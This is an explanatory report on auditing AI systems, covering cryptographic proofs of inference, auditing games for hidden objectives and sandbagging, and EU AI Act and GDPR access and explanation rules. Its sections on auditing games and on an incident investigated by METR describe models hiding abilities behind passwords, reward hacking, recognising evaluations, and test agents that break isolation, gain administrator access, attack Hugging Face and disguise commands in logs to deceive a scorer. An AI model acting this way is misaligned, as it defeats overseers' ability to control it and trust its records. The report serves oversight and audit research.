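Anyone with a text editor could forge the activations in an archive, and the auditor can use the weights to rule out only some forgeries. In the distance network, at least one of the two hidden units is always zero, so the pair (3, 2) cannot have come from it. But the pair (3, 0) passes this check whether it came from a real applicant or someone made it up.

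To confirm it, the auditor needs the applicant's input and must recompute the activations, which means running at least part of the model. For a large network, the auditor also has to allow for small differences in the results, because different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently.

The alternative is to bind the activations to their origin when the system produces them. For each decision, the company could give an outside party a cryptographic commitment to the input, the activations, the time and the hash of the model. It could not then alter the record undetected, but it could still commit to activations it had invented from the start. Preventing this requires evidence that the committed model computed the activations.

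### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof can provide this evidence. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for using such proofs in AI audits.

The company first rewrites the network's computation as a series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, called a circuit. Functions such as ReLU do not fit this form, so the proof instead shows that each of their input-output pairs appears in a fixed table. The basic statement to be proved is that the company knows secret weights w for which C(x, w) = y, where C is the circuit, x the input and y the output.

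This statement is too weak for an audit. For the input (7, 4) and the output 3, countless sets of weights would satisfy it, and most of them would give different outputs for other inputs. The proof therefore also has to refer to the model that the company committed to:

```
The company knows weights w such that
    C(x, w) = y    and    commitment(w) = c
```

The auditor sees x, y and c and can check the proof, but learns nothing more about w. The proof can also hide the input, and the company might then show only that the input belongs to an approved dataset.

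The proof shows that a particular computation took place. Scaramuzza and colleagues leave the auditor to decide whether this satisfies the law. Suppose Lena Brandt has five years of experience and the company uses network B, which gives every woman one point less than a man with the same experience. A proof that the certified network gave her 14 points would be valid but would not reveal the unfairness. A second proof, that the same network gave 15 points to a man with five years of experience, would reveal the difference without disclosing the weights.

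The company has to run the model, so this is not static inspection, and proving the computation takes far more computation than doing it. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full proofs appropriate for audits on demand. They tested their framework on networks up to MobileNet-v2, an image classifier designed for phones. As the circuits grew, the work of coordinating the steps stayed stable and became negligible compared with the work of producing the proofs.

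Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe one that proves only a random sample of requests and links the rest in a chain of hashes. If the company proves 1% of its decisions, cannot predict which ones will be sampled, and has used the wrong model for 100 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 300 decisions it is about 95%. Another method splits the computation among several parties and inserts test inputs at random. It took 22.1 seconds on the language model Llama-2-7B and relies on the parties not colluding. Special processors can also provide evidence of which program they ran, but the auditor then has to trust the manufacturer.

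### The same weights in different systems

Even if an auditor knows which weights a company runs, other parts of the system can change the outcome. Suppose the company uses a language model to score CVs from 0 to 100 and recommends everyone who scores at least 70 for an interview. Lena Brandt, whose CV mentions 18 months of parental leave, scores 80. The table gives four hypothetical changes that leave the weights as they are.

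| Part of the system | Change | Possible result for Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model | Adds "prefer applicants without gaps in employment" | Her score drops to 60 |
| Document store, which supplies the job requirements | Returns an old job description that requires a driving licence | She loses points for a licence the job does not need |
| Tools, the actions the model can take | Allows the model to send emails | She receives a rejection before a recruiter has read her CV |
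| Output filter, which checks replies before anyone sees them | Blocks replies that mention family or health | Her recommendation never reaches the recruiter |

An auditor who examined the checkpoint would find the same file in every case. To find the cause, the auditor would need the prompt, the documents, the list of tools and the filter's rules, each in the version in use on the day of the decision.

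Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained language models to hide their abilities unless the input contained a password. Each model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with the password than without it. If a developer put such a password in one product's system prompt but not in another's, the same checkpoint would seem strong in the first product and weak in the second.

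A filter can also make a product safer than its weights alone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available. For these tests, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that detect hacking requests, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An audit of GPT-5.6 Sol's weights could not have shown whether the filters were on.

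### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, the game measures how well different kinds of access work.

In the best-known auditing game, Marks and colleagues (2025) used a language model trained to exploit flaws in a reward model (a program that scores a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. The teams with access to the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, and the team limited to queries did not. This supports giving auditors more than query access, but it does not show that the weights alone are enough, because the successful teams could have found the objective from a revealing document in the training data.

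AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, allows a more detailed comparison. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models. They trained each model on either sample conversations or invented documents about the behaviour, then used one of two kinds of training to teach it not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

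| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | How the tool uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | Chat only |
| Text completion with many prompts | 58.0% | The model continues raw text outside the chat format |
| User persona with many prompts | 53.2% | The model writes the user's next message |
| Prefilling with many prompts | 51.6% | The model continues a reply that the auditor has begun |
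| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | The tool adds a vector to the activations during the reply |

The most successful tools required no access to the model's internals. The five tools that did use internals averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, in one group of models trained on invented documents and then on ordinary examples of not confessing. They made almost no difference in the models trained on sample conversations. The agent ignored or misread useful evidence from some tools.

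Every tool in AuditBench ran the model, including those that used its internals. To obtain activations, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 general prompts. The benchmark therefore does not measure how well static inspection would do. It also does not measure false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behavior. In practice, a regulator would not consider an audit successful if nine of its ten allegations were wrong.

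Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did slightly better on AuditBench in *Introspection Adapters*. They extended Goel and colleagues' method, in which an adapter makes a model describe its own training. They trained one adapter on models with many kinds of planted behaviour, then rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. Agents with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that used the model's internals. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for their best tool.

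The adapter gave less complete results on a replica of Marks and colleagues' model. The model's answers to 100 questions disclosed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without the adapter. None of the answers disclosed the objective behind all of these behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model. The adapter was also worse at finding behaviours that the base model had before the adapter's training. For two such behaviours, correct descriptions fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10%.

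This kind of adapter can memorise the models it trains on. Boëlle and colleagues reduced this memorisation by averaging the weights of pairs of training models to create new examples, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. Their method, like Goel and colleagues', runs the audited model.

Taylor and colleagues' auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute did include models that hid nothing. Auditors had 160 person-hours to study five models, two of which hid their abilities. They could use conversations, prompts and probes on activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that hid their abilities and wrongly flagging all three that did not.

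Conversations with the dishonest models were misleading because the models had learned to imitate a weaker one. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one dishonest model, but they also reacted to harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the opposing team had planted to cause confusion. Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on the two dishonest models. It reported hidden abilities in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models with none to hide, but did not identify the specific behaviour.

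In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the dishonest models' full performance. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the training sometimes improved honest models too. With one team and so few models, these scores are not reliable estimates of how often each method works. They do show that access to internals can make auditors more confident without making their conclusions more accurate.

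### Tests that a company or a model can recognise

The results of the auditing games favour running the model, but behavioural tests cover few inputs. If one CV in 100,000 contains a backdoor's trigger, a random test of 1,000 CVs has about a 1% chance of including the trigger.

The company can also change its answers when it recognises an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the terms Japanese regulators used to search its public advertisement library for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scams than users did.

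Very few changes are enough to hide discrimination. Suppose an auditor tests n₁ women and n₀ men and allows a gap of at most ε between their acceptance rates. If the true gap in the test is d, the number of answers m that the company has to change is:

```
m ≥ (|d| − ε) × the smaller of n₁ and n₀
```

With 200 women and 200 men, a company can hide a gap that exceeds the limit by one percentage point by giving two false answers. An auditor can include inputs whose true answers they know, but with 20 such inputs among the 400, they would have only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the two false answers, even if the company could not tell which inputs those were.

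Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger set of questions, while cryptography hides which answers the auditor reads. If the set contained 2,000 women and 2,000 men, hiding the same gap across all of them would take at least 20 false answers instead of two. The method doesn't require access to the weights, but it works only if the regulator can make the company follow it.

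A model may also recognise a test without any help from the company. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which leading language models could tell when they were being evaluated and behaved differently. METR found that, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents wrongly believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work to check how they had solved their tasks. They therefore looked for ways to deceive it, and developed a technique for making a record show a different command from the one that had run.

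Such cases are the main argument for looking inside models. In early September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's methods for checking models, wrote that such auditing "is starting to get really hard". He called for new techniques, such as those based on studying models' internals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him and describes Google DeepMind's search for differences between the reasoning a model gives and its internal state.

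Stored weights have an advantage over activations because they stay the same whether or not someone is examining them. If an auditor obtains activations from test prompts, a model that recognises the test may produce different ones than it would in ordinary use. The white-box tools in AuditBench could have this problem, since they relied on activations from standard investigation prompts. An auditor could avoid it by using activations saved during ordinary use, if the company has them and can show where they came from.

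### What records revealed about the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation shows how much an auditor can learn without running the main model involved. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning.

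These records were enough to reconstruct most of the events. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on 8 July one of them set up a message board in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and by 11 July about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that errors in the test had made impossible, and were looking for a way to make the scorer accept a false solution. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. An analysis of the model's weights could not have shown any of this, because the events depended on the tasks, the shared software and the other agents.

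The first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete because OpenAI had selected it by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR asked for more and received 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some it already had. To test how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They estimated that they had over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

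Some records were also false. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained commands that agents had disguised. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system behind the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but cannot rule it out.

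The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of tokens. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze them. The model made mistakes and often adopted the agents' point of view. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called its analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

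The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. These gaps exist partly because OpenAI and METR had agreed on the questions in advance. Older transcripts and training data might have helped with the first two. But records of what a model did in one set of circumstances cannot establish what it would have done in others, and running it again in those circumstances is the most direct way to find out. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations of serious incidents to examine what motives drove a model and how they arose from its training and deployment.

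### Explaining a system from its past decisions

Records of ordinary decisions can also help explain a system that the auditor cannot run. SHAP and LIME, two common methods for explaining a decision, change parts of the input and measure how the output changes. By default, SHAP needs 500 additional runs for each explanation and LIME needs 5,000. Explaining the decisions for 1,000 applicants would therefore take 500,000 runs with SHAP or 5 million with LIME. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses only existing inputs and outputs.

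Their method learns a separate function for each feature of the input, such as years of experience or the presence of a career break. It then predicts the system's decision C(x) from their sum:

```
C(x) ≈ F( f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + G )
```

G is the starting estimate for someone about whom nothing is known, and F turns the sum into a probability. During training, the method repeatedly hides randomly chosen features, so each function has to be useful even when others are missing. A function's value can be positive or negative, and the feature whose function has the value furthest from zero should most change a person's guess about the decision.

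The features can include ones that the system did not receive. Network C, for example, does not know applicants' sex, but its career-break rule leads it to accept 40% of women and 90% of men. If equal numbers of women and men apply, it accepts 65% overall. An auditor who adds sex to the records would find that learning an applicant is a woman lowers her estimated chance of acceptance from 65% to 40%. The method would therefore give some importance to sex, even though changing the sex on an application would have no effect.

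The method of Rawal and colleagues is useful for detecting unequal outcomes, but it does not identify their cause, and they make no causal claim for it. Its explanations can differ from SHAP's even in direction. In a test on diabetes prediction, it treated age as lowering a 30-year-old's predicted risk, while SHAP treated age as raising it. The method measures what helps to predict the output, while SHAP measures what happens to the output when an input changes.

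Rawal and colleagues also tested their method on a language model that predicts the outcome of court appeals. They compared the passages the method marked as important with those people had marked. The method scored 0.77 on a version of AUROC weighted by passage length, slightly above SHAP's 0.74. But agreement with people is limited evidence of the method's accuracy, since a model may base its decision on different passages than a person would.

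Past decisions have an advantage over a checkpoint because they come from the whole system, including the prompt, adapters and filter that the company actually used. But they don't show anything that no past applicant triggered, such as the "Norling certificate" backdoor. The auditor also has to check that the company has not left out inconvenient cases. One way is to trace a sample from the other end, as METR did with the messages. The auditor could ask 100 job applicants whether and when they were rejected, then look for those decisions in the company's records.

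## What EU law requires on explanation and access to models

An auditor may need legal powers to get a company's complete record of decisions. In the EU, these powers come mainly from the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system, as a bank does when it buys one for credit scoring.

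The Act regulates whole systems, and a checkpoint is only one part of a system. According to the definition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system infers "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment.

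### When the duties apply

In July 2026, the EU postponed the main duties on high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the duties were postponed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervision. It is separate from the pending proposal on the definition of personal data.

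| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR, including the right to information about automated decisions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | National authorities' access powers under Article 74, and the Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers |
| 20 November 2026 | National rules under the new Consumer Credit Directive |
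| 2 December 2027 | Articles 11 to 15 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 11 to 15 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

National authorities therefore have their access powers more than a year before they can enforce Articles 11 to 15 against a credit-scoring company. Article 111 also exempts most systems placed on the market before those articles apply, unless someone significantly changes the systems' design.

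A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without such standards, each provider has to describe its own solutions in detail, and an authority has to judge them one by one. The Commission is also writing guidelines. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes July 2026 drafts that cover which systems count as high-risk and the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

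### Whether the duties concern outputs, process or internals

None of the provisions on high-risk systems requires a mechanistic explanation, which would show how a network's internal parts produce its output.

| Provision | Requirement | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation | How the provider built and tested the system |
| Article 12 | Automatic logs | What happened while the system was running |
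| Article 13 | Deployers can interpret the output | Outputs |
| Article 14 | People can oversee and override the system | Outputs and the people who use them |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Outputs, and protection against tampering |
| Article 86 | Explanation of a decision | One person's decision |

The technical documentation is the largest of these requirements. Annex IV, in the wording the European Commission published in May 2026, covers the system's purpose, the origin and selection of its training data, its accuracy for particular groups of people, its risk management, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. An auditor cannot reliably reconstruct any of this from weights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendments simplify the documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for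 somewhat larger ones.

Annex IV requires the provider to describe "the general logic of the AI system" and "the relevance of the different parameters". Engineers often call a model's weights parameters, but here the word more plausibly refers to the factors the designers chose, such as income or payment history. The phrase appears in a list of design choices, next to what the system "is designed to optimise for". If it referred to weights, a provider would have to do something nobody can do, which is to state the relevance of each of several billion weights.

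Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to Prighter's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. These purposes don't require a company to save activations. A log of the time, input, model version and score would be more useful to an authority than activations without that context.

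Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions that include the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks, but must include information that helps explain the output only "where applicable". A bank might need to know, for example, that a score of 60 means roughly a 5% chance of default and that the score is less reliable for people who recently moved to the country. The bank can use both facts without knowing anything about the model's hidden layers.

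Article 14 is more relevant to research on model internals. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Either a probe or a chart of the factors that lowered a score could count as an interpretation tool. The words "for example" and "available" make it hard to argue that a provider has to invent a new method.

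Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse the output and be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover effective human oversight. The evidence has to include how people behave. If loan officers follow 999 of 1,000 recommendations, an authority would want to know whether any of those 999 were mistakes that nobody noticed.

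Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*. Measuring accuracy requires comparing outputs with the truth, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning research on robustness concerns unwanted changes in outputs. Article 15 doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so a provider has to justify the level it chose.

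Static inspection has its clearest role in the cybersecurity part of Article 15. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the article requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures against "model poisoning", which means tampering with components that someone else has already trained. One such measure could be for a provider that downloads a language model to scan its weights for backdoors. The article does not require this method, and a clean scan would be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, since detectors often miss kinds they were not designed for.

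### Explaining a decision to the person affected

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision". The right covers most uses in Annex III, including credit.

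The start date of this right is open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, but the high-risk duties for credit systems start in December 2027. A bank could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 against it before then.

Someone refused credit may not need Article 86, because Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. In its SCHUFA judgment of 2023 (Case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A scoring company may therefore have these duties even when the bank makes the final choice.

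In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment of her creditworthiness. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

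The following example uses an invented scoring rule and a bank that rejects anyone with a score below 50:

```
score = 40 + 2 × (years in current job) − 10 × (missed payments in the past year)
```

Jonas Weber has been in his job for four years and has missed one payment, so he scores 38 and the bank rejects him. The bank could tell him that it would have accepted him with five years in the job and no missed payments, or with ten years and one missed payment. An auditor could read the scoring rule from the stored weights without running the model, but only if the file included labels for the inputs. The auditor would still need Weber's data and the bank's cut-off to explain his rejection.

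For a neural network, a company would usually find such alternatives by changing Weber's data and rerunning the model. A formal verifier could also search for them using the weights, since finding a nearby input that scores at least 50 is the same kind of problem as finding a violation. Neither method requires understanding what the hidden units do.

Under the same judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would expose a business secret.

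Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation only where other EU law doesn't already do so, so the GDPR will usually cover a fully automated loan refusal. Article 86 may add something when a loan officer decides with the help of a score. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it exists alongside the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. For consumer loans, the new Consumer Credit Directive also lets people request human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender uses an automated system to assess them.

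*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A list of general factors, such as "income, employment and payment history", would not meet this standard for Weber. He needs to know that he lost 10 points for the missed payment, so that he can check whether he really missed it.

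### Access to high-risk systems

Explanations to individuals reveal little about a system as a whole, so the Act gives assessors and authorities further access. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Annex VII, in the European Commission's text of April 2026, sets out its access to an AI system in stages:

1. The notified body examines the technical documentation.
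2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
3. It may require further evidence or tests from the provider.
4. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it may make a reasoned request for access to the "trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters".

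An audit of stored vectors would therefore start with the evidence that comes last under Annex VII. A notified body that had doubts about a system but examined only its weights would also fail in its duty to test the system. At the final stage, the notified body isn't limited to reading the weights, so it could also ask to run the model.

The annex also allows the notified body to visit the premises where the provider designs and tests the system, and to run additional tests during periodic audits. The provider must report any intended change that could affect compliance. A cryptographic hash of the certified checkpoint would help the notified body detect an unreported change, though the annex does not require one.

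Few providers will go through this procedure. Article 43 requires a notified body mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, when the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. Providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own systems under Annex VI, so an outsider with legal power to demand evidence usually gets involved only after the product is on the market.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as it needs them for its work. The authority can also obtain source code on a reasoned request, but only if the code is necessary to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

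Article 74 does not mention weights. A regulator could argue that "source code" includes them, because the code cannot produce a decision without them. But Annex VII names trained models and parameters separately from data and documents, which suggests lawmakers would have named them in Article 74 if they had meant to include them. The omission matters because source code often reveals little about a learned system. The hiring networks A and B, for example, could run on the same program, because only their weights differ.

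The authority may also be able to use its powers under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, which Article 74 of the AI Act leaves intact. Article 14 of that regulation allows authorities to demand technical information, including access to embedded software, and to acquire samples of a product and reverse-engineer them. If a company sells a scoring program that runs on a bank's own computers, a sample could include the weights. If the company offers the score as an online service, the authority can buy scores but doesn't automatically receive a copy of the model. A provider might object that these general powers cannot override the AI Act's stricter conditions for access to source code.

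Article 74 normally makes the financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for AI systems that a bank or other regulated financial institution sells or uses in direct connection with its financial services. A supervisor that already examines a bank's lending may have repayment records that would be more useful for checking accuracy than anything in the checkpoint.

### Access to general-purpose models

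The Commission has broader powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems. Under Article 91, it can request documentation and other information from a model's provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when that information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. For these evaluations, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program use another, so the most obvious form of access is running the model.

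Weights do not appear in Article 92 either, but the Commission has since filled this gap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, lists what a request may cover:

- access through an API, or the internal access that the provider's employees have;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model".

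The last item would let an evaluator read and change activations while the model runs, and so test whether the model uses a trait that a probe has found. Including the hosting infrastructure also helps establish which weights, adapters and filters users actually receive.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand a copy of the weights just because the regulation lists them. But the provider must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A limit of 100 queries a day, for example, could make a search for rare behaviour meaningless. The Commission may also set minimum speeds and require the provider to disable logs that would track the Commission's access. Without those logs, it is harder for a provider to recognise an evaluation and change the answers, as Meta reportedly did with searches by Japanese regulators.

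The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before appointing them, it must check their security arrangements and consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. A provider that refuses access risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can block a model's release on preliminary evidence of an infringement.

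These powers have applied only since August 2026. As of early October, the Commission does not appear to have published a decision requiring access to a model's weights, so it is not yet known how it will judge when less intrusive access is insufficient.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models rely mainly on testing. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it that month, but providers that follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance.

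The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It commits signatories to evaluate what a model can and tends to do, using methods such as question sets, practical tasks, attempts to defeat its safeguards and studies of how much it helps people. All of these methods require running the model. The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators in many cases, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe enough and for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators must have enough time, resources and access to work properly. Depending on the method, access can include the model's internals, but signatories do not have to give a mechanistic account of their models.

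### A credit scorer that submits only weights and embeddings

Suppose a company sells credit scores to three banks, and a national authority opens an investigation in 2028, when Articles 11 to 15 apply. The company submits a checkpoint and the embeddings of 200,000 past loan applicants, and claims the authority needs nothing else. Each embedding is the vector that the network's last layer turned into a score.

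| Provision | What the files could support | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11, Annex IV | The network's size, and perhaps its relation to a known base model | Purpose, design choices, data sources, risk management, signed test reports |
| Article 12 | That someone ran the network on some inputs | Dates, inputs, model versions and scores |
| Article 13 | For a very small network, how inputs affect the score | Instructions for the banks, known limits, accuracy for different groups |
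| Article 14 | Almost nothing | What loan officers see, their training, and how often they overrule a score |
| Article 15 | A formal proof of a stated property, or signs of tampering | Repayment records, tests on new applicants, security measures |
| Article 86 and the GDPR | For a very small network, which changes would raise a score | The person's data, the cut-off and the bank's part in the decision |

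The submission fails Article 11 because the documentation is missing. Under Article 83, missing documentation is a formal breach. The authority does not need to examine the weights or show that the network is inaccurate or unfair before ordering the company to supply it.

For Article 15, the authority might be able to run a verifier on the weights to prove that an additional missed payment never raises anyone's score, for any combination of inputs within a stated range. It would need to know the architecture and what each input represents. The proof would rule out one kind of absurd decision, but it would not show that the scores predict who repays, because a network that gave everyone the same score would also pass.

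To measure accuracy, the authority needs to know whether borrowers repaid their loans. Two applicants with identical applications have identical embeddings, even if one repaid and the other defaulted. The authority also could not observe whether the applicants the banks rejected would have repaid, even with full access to the system, because they never received a loan.

The authority could compute all 200,000 scores by multiplying each embedding by the weights of the last layer. This runs part of the model, so it goes beyond static inspection, though nothing in the Act forbids it. The scores would be good evidence about past decisions only if the embeddings were genuine, the company had used this checkpoint at the time, and the banks had not adjusted the results. Each bank may also have set a different cut-off.

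In a check for bias, a probe might show that the embeddings reveal an applicant's nationality, but not that nationality affects the score. To compare error rates between groups, the authority needs reliable data on who belongs to each group. Some of this data, such as ethnic origin and health, has special protection under EU law. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems, so each of the three banks could also use such data to check for bias if strictly necessary.

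The embeddings themselves are very probably personal data for the company, so it can't treat them as anonymous when it stores them or sends them to anyone else.

The files would not help Weber, the rejected applicant, because his embedding is just a list of numbers. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company cannot meet its duty to explain by giving him a formula he can't understand. The company and the bank would have to find out what lowered his score and tell him in ordinary language.

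The authority's best next step would be to request the documentation, datasets and logs under Article 74. If doubts remained, it could ask the company to run agreed tests, then request the source code. Inspecting the weights could help it choose those tests. For example, if one input had unusually large weights, the authority could vary that input first.

### The case for deeper access, and the objections

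The strongest legal argument for adding model weights to Article 74 is that the Act already provides for similar access elsewhere. A notified body assessing a face-recognition system can obtain the trained model as a last resort, and the Commission can request the weights of a general-purpose model. A national authority investigating a credit or hiring system has no equally explicit power, even though no notified body will normally have examined that system before its release.

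Deeper access would also help when tests are unreliable, for example because a backdoor is not triggered or the provider recognises the audit. Marks and colleagues' auditing game supports giving authorities both the training data and the weights, since the successful teams had both.

The requirements could also encourage better methods. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer says that oversight will be challenging when people cannot understand how a system makes decisions, and that the Act may push developers to study the problem further.

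Companies object that weights are trade secrets. Annex VII of the Act makes access to models subject to EU law on trade secrets, and Article 78 binds authorities to confidentiality. In proceedings against general-purpose model providers, the Commission can show sensitive documents to a few named outside lawyers and technical experts, if necessary on its own premises. The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* likewise requires an authority or a court to examine the information first, rather than letting secrecy rule out access altogether. These arrangements answer much of the objection when the recipient is a public authority, but they are less reassuring when an outside expert has worked for a competitor, which is why the 12-month check on contracts matters.

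Security is a more serious objection for the most capable models. Once a copy of the weights leaves the developer's systems, anyone who steals it can run the model without its filters. A leak can be punished under confidentiality rules, but the copy can't be recalled. The Commission can also have logs disabled. Those logs would show the provider what an evaluator tested, but they might also reveal a theft. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms and remote interfaces, which would avoid handing over a copy.

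Methods for explaining a model's mechanism are still immature, which is a good reason not to require such explanations yet. Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly identified a poisoned language model, its explanation was wrong. If the law required written explanations, providers could submit long, fluent reports with the same flaw, and an authority would have no reliable way to check them.

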